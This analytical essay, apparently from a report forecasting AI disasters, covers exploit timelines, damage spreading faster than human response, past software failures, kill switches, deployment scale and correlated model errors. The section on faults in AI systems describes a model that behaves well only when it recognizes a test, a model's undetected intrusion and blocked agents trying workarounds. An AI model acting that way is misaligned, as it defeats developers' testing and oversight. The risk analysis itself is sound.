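Estimates of the typical delay between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation vary widely. The security company Rapid7 found an average of three days for high-severity flaws in the third quarter of 2026, with 71% of exploitation starting within a week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports a median of 80 days for the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. Rapid7 tracked 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity, while Garrity counted all 495 flaws that his company, VulnCheck, newly recorded as exploited, a third of them in software for managing websites. The three-day figure is probably the better guide to the flaws that could do the most damage.

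Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports Google threat researchers' figures for the average time from a patch's release to the first attack on the flaw. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative figure means that attackers, on average, started before a patch existed. A few flaws that attackers used in secret for a long time could pull the average down this far. In Garrity's data, attackers had used only 23% of the exploited flaws by the day each was published, a slightly smaller share than the year before.

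Organizations patch much more slowly. Verizon's yearly study of data breaches found that they took a median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw after detecting it, up from 32 a year earlier. They had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as already under attack, down from 38% (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). Using data from February 2026, the credit rating agency Moody's found a median of 87 days for exploited flaws and 107 for others (Poireault, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, 2026). Moody's appears to count from disclosure instead of detection, which may explain some of the gap between 43 and 87 days.

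Even good organizations fix only 30% to 40% of their affected systems in the first week after detection, according to the Verizon study quoted in runZero's *Beyond bugs*, so attackers who start on day three will find most of them still unpatched. Defenders can respond by choosing which flaws to patch first. In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and let them put off the rest. The deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

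AI doesn't seem to account for all of this speed. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) says that attackers' use of AI has cut the time for defense from months to hours, but most of the fall in Google's figures came before 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and organizational failures. Even in the third quarter of 2026, only 8% of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked mentioned AI as a working part of an attack. Faster exploitation makes cyberattack a likely early source of harm whatever the cause, but forecasters shouldn't count the whole trend as AI uplift.

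### How defenders learn

Defenders also learn from failures, and they learn faster when failures are frequent and small. In the invented four-domain example, one successful cyberattack in 10,000 becomes a disaster, so defenders would usually see thousands of smaller attacks first. One successful biological attack in four becomes a disaster, so the first one could be, which would leave defenders no smaller attack to learn from.

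The history of the internet fits this pattern. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes how major incidents after the late 1990s led to safer ways of writing software, a cybersecurity profession, reporting rules and cyber insurance. The decline in destructive worms after 2004 was probably one result of these changes.

In a domain where defenders learn, harm tends to come early if it comes at all. Suppose cyberattack starts with the hazard rate from the example, 0.06 disasters a year, and better defenses cut the rate by 20% every year. The total future hazard is then 0.06 ÷ −ln 0.8, or about 0.27, giving a 24% chance that a cyberattack ever causes a disaster. About half of that hazard falls in the first three years. If the rate stayed at 0.06, the chance of a disaster within 25 years would be 78%.

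Recent data show little sign of such a decline. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that organizations patched known exploited flaws faster each year from 2022 to 2024, then more slowly in 2025, when 35% of affected systems were still unpatched after 28 days, compared with 27% in 2024. The median time from detecting a flaw to fixing it stayed at nine days, while the number of cases grew almost eightfold in four years, from 69 million to 527 million. Abbasi concludes that only automated patching can close the gap. His employer, Qualys, sells security software, but the figures do suggest that hiring more people to patch by hand won't be enough.

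Defenders also often take longer than attackers to find out what happened. An attacker usually knows within seconds, while organizations that discovered an intrusion themselves in 2025 took about nine days, and those that heard about it from outsiders took a median of 25 days.

AI could let defenders learn without first suffering an attack, by finding software flaws before criminals do. Garrity identified 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, of which attackers had exploited 14. That 1.3% share is about the same as for all flaws, so AI-found flaws don't seem especially dangerous. He thinks advanced models currently help defenders more. The National Academies expect AI to help attackers more in the near term, though they think it could favor defenders later. Their reason is that AI shortens the work of finding and exploiting a flaw more than the work of installing a patch safely, which often requires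 several teams to coordinate. Garrity's figures can't settle the disagreement because they cover only the first half of 2026, and attackers often exploit flaws months after publication.

### Faults in AI systems

With misaligned AI, the developer is the defender and gets good feedback on faults that are common and easy to see. If a model often deletes files it was told to keep, testers will notice within hours, and the developer can retrain and retest it. Such faults may cause a lot of minor harm, but they are unlikely to last long enough to cause a disaster.

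Testing is unlikely to reveal rare faults. The four-domain example assumed one serious failure in 10 million uses. A fault that rare would have a 1.4% chance of appearing at least once in the roughly 141,000 test runs that Anthropic's review covered. A billion uses a year would produce about 100 such failures, so the developer would learn about the fault from public use, if anyone reported it.

Developers can also miss a failure in their own tests. Anthropic took seven months to identify its model's January 2026 intrusion, which is slow even compared with learning cycles in biology, although the model had been working at software speed. A blocked agent can try many workarounds in an hour, so the calculation for 50 attempts can apply to a single task.

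Developers get the worst feedback on faults that their tests can't detect. Suppose a model has 100 faults and the tests can detect 90. After the developer fixes those 90, the tests find nothing, but ten faults remain. If the model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, more testing of the same kind will make the developer more confident without making the model safer. Developers could then learn quickly from early incidents with visible faults while the danger from hidden faults stayed the same, so a long run of clean results would be poor evidence that harm from misaligned AI will come late.

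## How fast damage spreads compared with human response

Attackers and defenders learn between attempts. Once an attack or fault is under way, the outcome depends on whether people can stop it before the damage exceeds the harm threshold. A small fault becomes a disaster when damage grows faster than people can notice it, decide what to do, and act.

### Doubling time and response time

Response time includes the time needed to notice a problem, work out what to stop, find someone with the authority to shut the system down if necessary, and carry out the decision. Detecting the problem sooner helps little if staff then spend five hours looking for a manager.

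Suppose a fault has done $1,000 of damage and the damage doubles every hour. If nothing limits it, after 24 hours it has grown about 17 million times (2^24), to $17 billion. If people stop it after six hours, it has grown 64 times, to $64,000. The time available before a disaster is

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ initial damage)

By this calculation, damage reaches the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53 in about 20 hours and the LEAP panel's $100 billion threshold in about 27 hours. The second threshold is 100 times as high but gives people less than seven extra hours to respond.

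Some responses take much longer than others, and the slow ones allow disasters. If response times average six hours and follow an exponential distribution, 3.6% of them exceed 20 hours. If AI halves the doubling time, the damage reaches $1 billion in ten hours instead of 20, and 19% of responses are too slow. The hazard rate is then 5.3 times as high, even though attackers make no more attempts and succeed no more often. In the invented four-domain example, if only cyberattack's hazard rate rose this much, its chance of causing the first disaster would rise from 48% to about 83%.

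Damage can't keep doubling forever. A worm runs out of vulnerable computers, and a trading firm runs out of money. If a worm starts on one of K vulnerable computers and doubles hourly at first, a logistic curve describes its spread:

computers infected after t hours = K × 2^t ÷ (K − 1 + 2^t)

Responding somewhat faster helps very little if the response is still much too slow. With a million vulnerable computers, the worm has infected 3% of them after 15 hours, 51% after 20 and 97% after 25. Cutting the response time from 20 hours to 15 would therefore save almost half the computers, but cutting it from 30 to 25 would save only about 3%.

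### Four failures without modern AI

Ordinary software can already do damage faster than people can respond, as four well-documented failures show.

| Event | Speed | Time to intervention | Loss | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer worm, 2003 | Doubled every 8.5 seconds at first | Up to an hour | At least 75,000 computers infected, with network outages | It ran out of vulnerable computers |
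| Flash crash, 2010 | Stock index futures fell over 5% in 4.5 minutes | 13 minutes after a large automated sale began | About $1 trillion in market value, briefly | An automatic pause in futures trading, then returning buyers |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 4 million unwanted trades | About 45 minutes | Over $460 million | Knight stopped sending orders |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | Over 100,000 computers a minute on average | 78 minutes | More than 8 million computers crashed | CrowdStrike withdrew the update, and customers recovered their machines |

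The Slammer worm exploited a flaw in Microsoft database software that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. The worm fitted in a single packet of data, so an infected computer could send out copies without waiting for replies. At its initial speed it would have reached 90% in under three minutes, but its own traffic clogged the networks.

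Many network operators began blocking the Slammer worm within an hour, which Moore and colleagues considered a quick response. The blocking reduced the remaining traffic but did not limit the number of infections. Slammer needed about 16 doublings to reach 75,000 computers, and an hour was long enough for more than 400 doublings. Code Red, a 2001 worm, doubled every 37 minutes, so it would only have tripled in an hour.

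The flash crash of May 6, 2010, began with a mutual fund company's automated sale of $4.1 billion in futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 stock index. According to MarketWatch's summary of the official investigation, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), the program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts.

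In the flash crash of May 2010, prices recovered almost as quickly as they had fallen, and the exchanges canceled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) puts the temporary loss at $1 trillion. Such an event would meet LEAP's $100 billion threshold only if a loss that lasts less than half an hour counts as damage.

Knight Capital, an American brokerage, had problems at every stage of its response. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the loss to a technician who missed one of eight servers when installing new code. An obsolete function on that server kept sending orders for customer requests that Knight had already filled.

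Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that combined trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from. Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and technicians searched for the fault while the system kept trading. They then removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated the obsolete function on those servers too. Knight's eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute of the malfunction.

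CrowdStrike took longer than Knight to stop its own failure, a faulty security update. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), but by then more than eight million devices had crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Some couldn't stay online long enough to download the correction and needed a workaround, as CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* explains. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that the number of connected Windows machines didn't return to about 99% of its earlier level until July 29, ten days after the update. The total harm therefore depended on both how many computers failed and how long each stayed out of use.

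Damage can spread this fast without AI. AI's main effect may be to let software make more of the decisions that people used to make. It could also make attacks harder to diagnose. Every copy of Slammer looked alike, so its traffic was easy to recognize and block, but the National Academies warn that AI agents could change tactics rapidly during an attack.

### Tightly coupled systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a general explanation of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984). A system is tightly coupled if each step quickly triggers the next and there is little slack, so people can't easily pause it or work around a failed part. It is complex if its parts interact in ways its designers didn't plan and its operators can't readily see. Tight coupling leaves less time to respond, and complexity slows diagnosis. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have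 a serious accident, however careful its staff are.

Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control replied to Perrow that well-trained organizations can run such systems for long periods with very few accidents. His theory is therefore more useful for identifying where a small fault could spread than for predicting how often it will.

Perrow also saw a conflict over who should have the authority to act. In a tightly coupled system, there is no time to discuss what to do, so rules need to be fixed in advance. If the system is also complex, no rule covers every surprise, so people on the spot need to be able to improvise. At Knight, technicians improvised, but a simple rule to disconnect first and investigate later would have limited the loss.

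Automated trading fits Perrow's description best because programs react to one another in fractions of a second, through markets that no single firm can see in full. Cloud computing fits it when a provider sends the same change to every customer at once, but providers can add slack by keeping regions separate. Power grids are tightly coupled because supply must match demand at every moment. Operators still have hours to catch a mistake by AI that forecasts tomorrow's demand, but they might have no time to catch one by AI that directly switches power lines.

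Military decision aids can be loosely coupled if a commander has time to question a recommendation, but they become more tightly coupled when each side fears that the other will strike within minutes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a survey of 111 national security professionals, who considered the greatest military risk to be AI speeding up decisions beyond human command. Of those surveyed, 62% named people's tendency to trust automated advice under time pressure as a top risk in nuclear command systems.

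For autonomous agents, coupling depends mostly on what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that drafts emails for a person to send leaves time for a check, but the same model with permission to change a company's live systems may not. Stix and colleagues advise that, before deploying an AI, organizations look for ways a failure could cascade through connected systems. A forecaster therefore needs to know what an AI's output triggers and how soon, as well as how capable the model is.

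### AI agents and their supervisors

An AI agent slows down if a person must approve every action. If an agent acts every two seconds and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check each action, it would keep 15 reviewers busy. Companies are likely to check only a sample of actions, or only those that another program marks as risky.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a conference in June that having a human in the loop for every AI agent action was unlikely to be realistic (Seers, Reuters, 2026). Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* cites a survey in which 52% of finance firms already used agentic AI.

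An agent can do office work without trading or moving money, so that figure doesn't show that agents already endanger the financial system. In April, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee said firms had not yet used agents in ways that posed a systemic risk (Insurance Journal, 2026). The Bank was nevertheless studying how agents might affect trading (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026).

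Evidence from cybersecurity is more worrying, though some of it comes from companies that sell protection. HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance* cites an estimate by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton that the average time an intruder takes to move beyond the first compromised machine ("breakout time") fell below 30 minutes in 2025. The fastest cases took seconds. Many security teams would still be sorting their first alerts. In the trade magazine POWER, Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy argues that AI can find and exploit a flaw within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover an intrusion and recover from it.

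AI can also speed up defense, but some parts more than others. The National Academies expect checking alerts and coordinating responses, such as installing patches, to be harder to speed up than an attack. Respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey likewise saw the biggest gaps in defense as institutional rather than technical. Better detection software would do little to shorten delays in getting authority to act.

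None of the survey's respondents was highly confident that operators could regain control of a cyber AI that had gone rogue. About 28% were somewhat confident, and 48% thought it depended entirely on how people had set the system up. These are opinions, and measurements of how long supervisors take to notice and stop a faulty agent would be more useful for forecasting. Few such measurements are available. In one, Anthropic took seven months to identify its model's January 2026 intrusion, but the company was reviewing old test runs, not monitoring a live emergency.

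### Why large financial losses may come before mass deaths

Digital domains are a likely first source of large financial losses because damage there can spread quickly. Software can copy itself or send orders at almost no cost, millions of computers run the same programs, and much of the world's money exists only as computer records. A mistaken trade or transfer can cause damage as soon as it goes through.

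Fast losses can still fall short of the thresholds for a disaster. Knight's loss was less than half of SB 53's $1 billion threshold for property damage, and a trading loss isn't property damage in the ordinary sense. Some of the loss was also other traders' gain, because Knight's orders moved prices in their favor. NotPetya's estimated $10 billion in damage was a tenth of LEAP's financial threshold.

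A digital failure usually kills people only through a further physical step, which often gives others time to intervene. A hospital without computers can use paper records for a while, and a backup generator can keep equipment running during a power cut. The danger grows if the outage outlasts these substitutes. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) notes that the worm disrupted data-entry terminals for emergency calls in Bellevue, Washington, even though its code contained nothing destructive.

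Harm can also spread slowly and still outpace the response. If a pathogen's infections doubled every three days and health authorities needed 30 days to detect and contain it, infections would grow about a thousandfold in that time. The doubling time is 30,000 times as long as Slammer's, but the pathogen could infect billions of people, whereas Slammer could reach only tens of thousands of vulnerable computers. A vehicle crash doesn't spread at all, but it can kill everyone aboard before anyone can respond. Identifying the domain where harm spreads fastest is therefore not enough to forecast which will cause the first mass deaths.

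### When automatic brakes work

Moore and colleagues concluded that defenses against worms as fast as Slammer had to be automatic. An automatic defense worked during the flash crash. At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system paused trading in the falling futures contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. The pause worked because a computer could measure the danger sign, a chain of price falls, and because stopping trading for five seconds did little harm.

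Other automatic pauses that afternoon made matters worse. Many trading firms' programs stopped trading when prices moved too far. Each pause was sensible for the firm, but so many firms withdrew at once that some shares had almost no buyers and sold for a penny.

The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in volatile shares while other exchanges continued as normal. CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports that some people thought the slowdown sent sell orders to exchanges with fewer buyers, while others thought it gave new buyers time to appear. Regulators then introduced circuit breakers that halted trading in a share for five minutes on every US exchange if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Because the halt applied everywhere, orders could not move to an exchange that was still open. Computer Weekly reports that British regulators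 are now considering similar limits for faulty AI trading models.

Staged updates limit damage by exposing only a few users at first. CrowdStrike already released its main software this way, but not its smaller, more frequent updates, one of which caused the 2024 failure. If it had sent the faulty update to 1% of the affected machines first, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of more than eight million. The company later promised to stage these updates too. But these updates help the software recognize new methods of attack, so customers who receive them last wait longer for that protection.

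A staged rollout limits damage only if the fault appears before the next stage begins. Knight installed its new code over several days, but the fault stayed hidden until August 1, when orders that used the new function arrived. An AI model that fails only in rare situations could likewise pass through every stage undetected.

A kill switch, which shuts a system down completely, is worth using automatically if

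chance that the alarm is right × harm avoided > cost of stopping

If only one alarm in 100 at Knight had been right, and a halt would then have prevented the full $460 million loss, automatic halts would have saved money as long as each cost less than $4.6 million. Such halts are harder to justify for a system that people need continuously. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record some members' concern that kill switches could disrupt critical functions. Network operators could safely block Slammer because it used a channel that carried little important traffic. If it had used the channel for ordinary web pages, blocking that channel could have done more harm than the worm.

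Physical systems can also take a long time to restart. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) relays a newspaper report that Iran-backed hackers broke into a British power plant, leading to a four-day shutdown. If operators shut down whenever they detect an intruder, an attacker may cause a blackout without learning to control the plant.

Shutting down an AI agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Turning off Claude Mythos 5 would not have removed the malicious package from the computers that had installed it. Automatic brakes are therefore likely to reduce the risk most in areas such as trading, where a pause does little harm and people can reverse many errors. They offer less protection where stopping is dangerous or the harm continues after the system stops.

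## Scale of deployment

How often an AI system does harm depends on how much people use it as well as on how often it fails:

expected harms per week = uses per week × chance of a serious failure per use

A very safe product can cause harm long before a dangerous one does if enough people use it. But the number of users can understate exposure, which MIT's survey defined as how far people, operations and assets interact with AI or depend on it. By that definition, a control system with one operator can expose a whole city.

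### A billion users and a rare failure

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. If its products seriously failed one user in ten million each week, there would be 120 serious failures a week, or one every 84 minutes. A specialist tool with 1,000 users and a one-in-10,000 chance of seriously failing each user each week would be 1,000 times as dangerous to each user, but its first serious failure would take ten weeks on average.

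Growth can cancel out improvements in safety. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, about a third more than seven months earlier. The failure rate per user would have had to fall by a quarter to keep the number of failures constant. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use the chatbot more often over time and for more kinds of task. If each use carries some risk, the risk per user rises even when the model stays the same.

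Chatbot failure rates seem to have fallen a lot. The evaluation group Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users in a mental health crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the relevant conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for older models such as GPT-4o. But many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so these aren't failure rates for ordinary use. Chatbot use has also grown since 2024, the date of the oldest models tested, so the total number of conversations in which chatbots reinforce delusions or mania could have risen or fallen.

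### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the shares of weekly active users who showed signs of acute distress. The last column of the table applies those shares to 1.2 billion users, assuming the shares haven't changed.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users, October 2025 | Number of people at 1.2 billion users |
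|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.8 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 840,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.8 million |

One person can show more than one sign, so adding up the rows would count some people twice. Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 wouldn't give a yearly total either, because the same people may return week after week. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work*, published in February 2026, gave no newer percentages.

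The estimates also depend on how well OpenAI detects rare conversations. Suppose 0.1% of users are planning suicide, and the detector catches all of them but also wrongly flags one in 2,000 other users. It would then flag 0.15% of users, and a third of those would be mistakes. The detector could also miss people who only hint at their intentions. OpenAI warns that later figures may not be comparable with these because its methods will change.

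None of this shows that ChatGPT caused the distress. Many people become suicidal or psychotic for reasons unrelated to chatbots, and some of them will turn to one for help. To estimate from the table how many people were harmed, a researcher would also need to know how often ChatGPT responds badly to someone in distress and how often a bad response makes the outcome worse.

In OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its updated model behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the remaining 9% shouldn't be applied to 1.8 million people. The test also didn't measure how often a bad response changes what a person does. Measuring that would require comparing similar people who did and didn't use the chatbot, or who used different versions of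 it. Lawsuits may establish what happened in individual cases, but not how common such cases are.

ChatGPT's effect could even be positive on balance. If it made matters worse for one in 1,000 of the 1.8 million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week, and better for two in 1,000, it would harm 1,800 people a week and help 3,600. The share of users showing these signs could be 0.15% whether the net effect was good or bad.

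Scale also makes it hard for people to check what a system is doing. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with reviewing disturbing messages. Spending five minutes a week on each of 1.8 million people would take 150,000 hours, or the full-time work of 3,750 reviewers.

### Scattered harms and single events

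The 120 weekly cases in the earlier example add up to 6,240 a year. If every case were a death, the total would be about 125 times the LEAP panel's threshold of 50, but it wouldn't meet the threshold because no single event would have killed 50 people. Similarly, the roughly $500 billion a year in worldwide cybercrime losses that Anterola and colleagues use as a baseline wouldn't meet a single-event threshold, because it is a total across many events.

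Some cases fall between a single incident and many separate ones. Suppose a faulty update makes a chatbot's serious failures 100 times as common for a week, until the company withdraws it. About 12,000 people would be affected, in different places and on different days, but all from one cause. People generally treat the 2024 CrowdStrike failure as one incident, even though the affected computers belonged to thousands of organizations. They might not do the same for 12,000 private conversations, so a forecasting question should specify whether a common cause is enough to make them one incident.

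### Correlated failure

A shared cause of failure matters even more for systems that many people depend on. Suppose AI software runs 1,000 water plants, and each plant has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. The expected number of failures is one a year whether the plants use different models or the same one, but plants that share a model are more likely to fail together.

| Source of the risk | Expected failures per year | Chance of at least one failure in a year | Chance that ten or more plants fail in a year |
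|---|---|---|---|
| Each plant has its own faults | 1 | 63% | About 1 in 9 million |
| A tenth of each plant's risk comes from a fault they all share | 1 | 59% | 1 in 10,000 |
| All of the risk comes from one shared fault | 1 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |

When plants share a model, the first failure comes later and is much larger. If one failed plant counts as a disaster, plants with separate faults will almost certainly have one first. If a disaster requires ten failed plants, plants with a shared fault are about 9,000 times as likely to have one in a given year as plants with separate faults. If only a tenth of the risk is shared, a ten-plant disaster is still about 900 times as likely as with separate faults.

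A good safety record is also less reassuring when all the plants run the same model. With separate faults, the chance of ten years without a failure is about 1 in 22,000, so a clean decade would be strong evidence that the software is safer than people thought. With one shared fault, the chance is 99%, so the operators would learn almost nothing from a clean decade.

Researchers worry about algorithmic monoculture, in which many institutions rely on the same model. The term comes from an analogy with planting a single crop that one disease can wipe out. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalized the concern in 2021. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), they argued that institutions that use the same model make the same errors and lose the benefit of having several decision-makers.

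Raghavan has since argued that critics of monoculture rely too much on the comparison with crops. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that using one algorithm everywhere makes the same person more likely to be shut out everywhere, and they think some other considerations favor a shared algorithm. The water plant example partly supports their caution, because the expected number of failures is the same in every row of the table. A shared fault is worse only if simultaneous failures do more damage than the same number of separate ones. That seems likely for water, power and hospitals, where neighboring sites normally help when one fails.

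### How similar leading models are

Buying from different companies would protect the plants only if the companies' models failed in different situations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

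Random choice is too low a baseline for shared errors, because any model is more likely to pick some wrong answers than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for this by using other models to estimate how likely each wrong answer was to be picked. It compared 38 models on ten benchmarks, using a scale on which 0 means no more shared failure than chance and 1 means that two models always fail together with the same answer. Typical pairs scored about 0.14. Some overlap therefore remains after the correction, though much less than the 60% figure suggests.

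They also looked for a way to pick models that fail differently. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning barely helped. Comparing models by how well a compression program could shrink their answers together worked better. The pairs this measure rated most different scored 0.086 for shared failures, about half the 0.167 of the most similar pairs, but still shared more failures than chance would predict.

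Shared errors are a problem for anyone who uses one model to check another, because the models' agreement can be mistaken for confirmation. In a small exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gave 46 difficult science questions to GPT-4.1 and three Claude models. All four got six of them wrong, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, both tended to give it consistently.

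Two models that choose the same wrong answer on a chemistry exam might not both open the wrong valve in a control room, and shared errors between pairs of models don't establish that 1,000 sites would fail at once. Tieman and Markou point out that an agent's behavior also depends on its instructions, memory and tools, which they didn't test. Plants that set up the same model differently might avoid some shared failures.

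*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak models from the same company. The paper also explains that the market may not correct this, because each firm does best by choosing the most capable model available, even though firms would be safer collectively with a more varied mix. If the pattern holds outside simulations, better models could make individual failures rarer but a large simultaneous failure more likely.

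### How concentrated the suppliers are

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues warns that a small number of models, mostly American and Chinese, underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. A fault in one of these models could affect every application that depends on it.

The consumer market looks very concentrated. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI said that people spent four times as long on ChatGPT as on all other AI apps combined, which would be 80% of the total. OpenAI was promoting its own growth, and the figure can only be rough, because the company gave the same multiple for the next largest app alone. OpenAI's lead may also have shrunk. CTV News relays reports that the company took longer than it had hoped to reach a billion users as competition increased.

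Time spent in consumer apps is a poor guide to which models banks and utilities use. OpenAI also sells access to its models to other companies, whose software was sending and receiving more than 15 billion tokens (fragments of words) a minute. Many people therefore depend on OpenAI's models through other companies' products. To estimate the risk of a correlated failure, a forecaster would need to know what share of each critical industry relies on the same model and how many of those organizations could quickly switch to another.

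### Agents, code and vehicles

Autonomy increases exposure because a system that works unattended takes far more actions in a week than a person can request from a chatbot. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reports that in September 2026 more than 35 million people a week used ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's products for office work and programming. They are only about 3% of OpenAI's users, but if each of them triggered 1,000 agent actions a week and every other user sent 20 messages, agent actions would make up about 60% of all uses.

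OpenAI has since introduced "dots", always-on assistants with their own cloud computers and browsers. 爱范儿's *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026) reports that they keep working when nobody is watching. An assistant that acted once a minute would take 10,080 actions a week, about 500 times as many as a person sending 20 messages a week. Its failure rate per action would have to be about 500 times lower to produce the same number of failures.

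An agent's errors are more likely to cause harm when it has credentials, such as passwords and access keys. A chatbot's bad advice does damage only if someone follows it. If people follow it one time in 100, an agent that carries out its own mistakes will do harm 100 times as often at the same error rate. IT之家 reports that 2.5 million businesses use OpenAI's products. If one in ten of them gave agents access to live systems, a fault shared by those agents could affect 250,000 businesses.

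Exposure to faults in AI-written code depends on how many computers run the code and for how long. A faulty routine that a model writes once can run millions of times without anyone using the model again. Different models may also write the same faults. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents, running 23 models, write 48 versions of one program. Many of the versions failed on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson had found the same with human programmers decades earlier, but a few models can now write code for far more organizations than any team of programmers could.

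For automated vehicles, the natural measure of exposure is miles driven. Suppose a fleet has one fatal crash per 200 million miles. It would have about one a year at 4 million miles a week, and two a week at 400 million. Almost all of these crashes would kill only a few people each, so even a very large fleet might never pass a threshold of 50 deaths in one event. The exception is a fault that reaches every vehicle in the same software update and appears in conditions many of them meet at once, such as the first heavy snow of the winter.

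## Existing defenses and safety regulation

A widely used product can still be very safe. Airlines made about 40 million flights in 2024, and 244 people died on them, according to the International Air Transport Association. Decades of regulation help explain why so few people died. Consumer AI is used even more and regulated much less, so forecasters can expect some of the earliest AI deaths to come from it, even if no single event kills many people.

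### What a mature safety regime does

Aviation, nuclear power and medical devices have similar safety practices. Each practice lowers some part of the hazard rate.

Requiring approval before use lowers the chance of a serious error and keeps use near zero until a regulator is satisfied. Under US rules for airliners, a failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. Some approval rules are less strict. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets many medical devices onto the market if they are similar enough to an existing one.

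Redundancy means having a backup for each vital part, so that one error doesn't become an accident. If a part fails once in 10,000 flights and its backup fails independently at the same rate, both fail on the same flight once in 100 million. If even 1% of the failures have a cause that disables both parts, the rate rises to about one in a million. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, had no backup for the software that was meant to prevent overdoses, because its makers had left out the mechanical interlocks of an earlier model. At least six patients received massive overdoses, and several died.

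Mandatory incident reports help stop a fault from causing repeated harm. Suppose ten companies sell products with the same flaw, which kills one person a month across all ten. A company that hears only about its own customers would see its third death after about 30 months, when 30 people have died across all ten companies. A regulator that receives every report would see the third death after three months.

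After an accident, independent investigators look for the cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board doesn't approve aircraft, so it has no earlier approval to defend. A regulator can also withdraw a product from use. In 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom power plant because operators had been sleeping on duty, although no accident had happened.

The table compares these practices with their closest equivalents for American chatbots.

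| Practice | What it reduces | Closest equivalent for chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | Errors per use | The developer's own testing |
| Redundancy | Chance that an error does harm | Filters and monitoring that the developer chooses |
| Mandatory incident reports | Repeated errors | Yearly reports on crisis referrals by makers of companion chatbots in California, from July 2027 |
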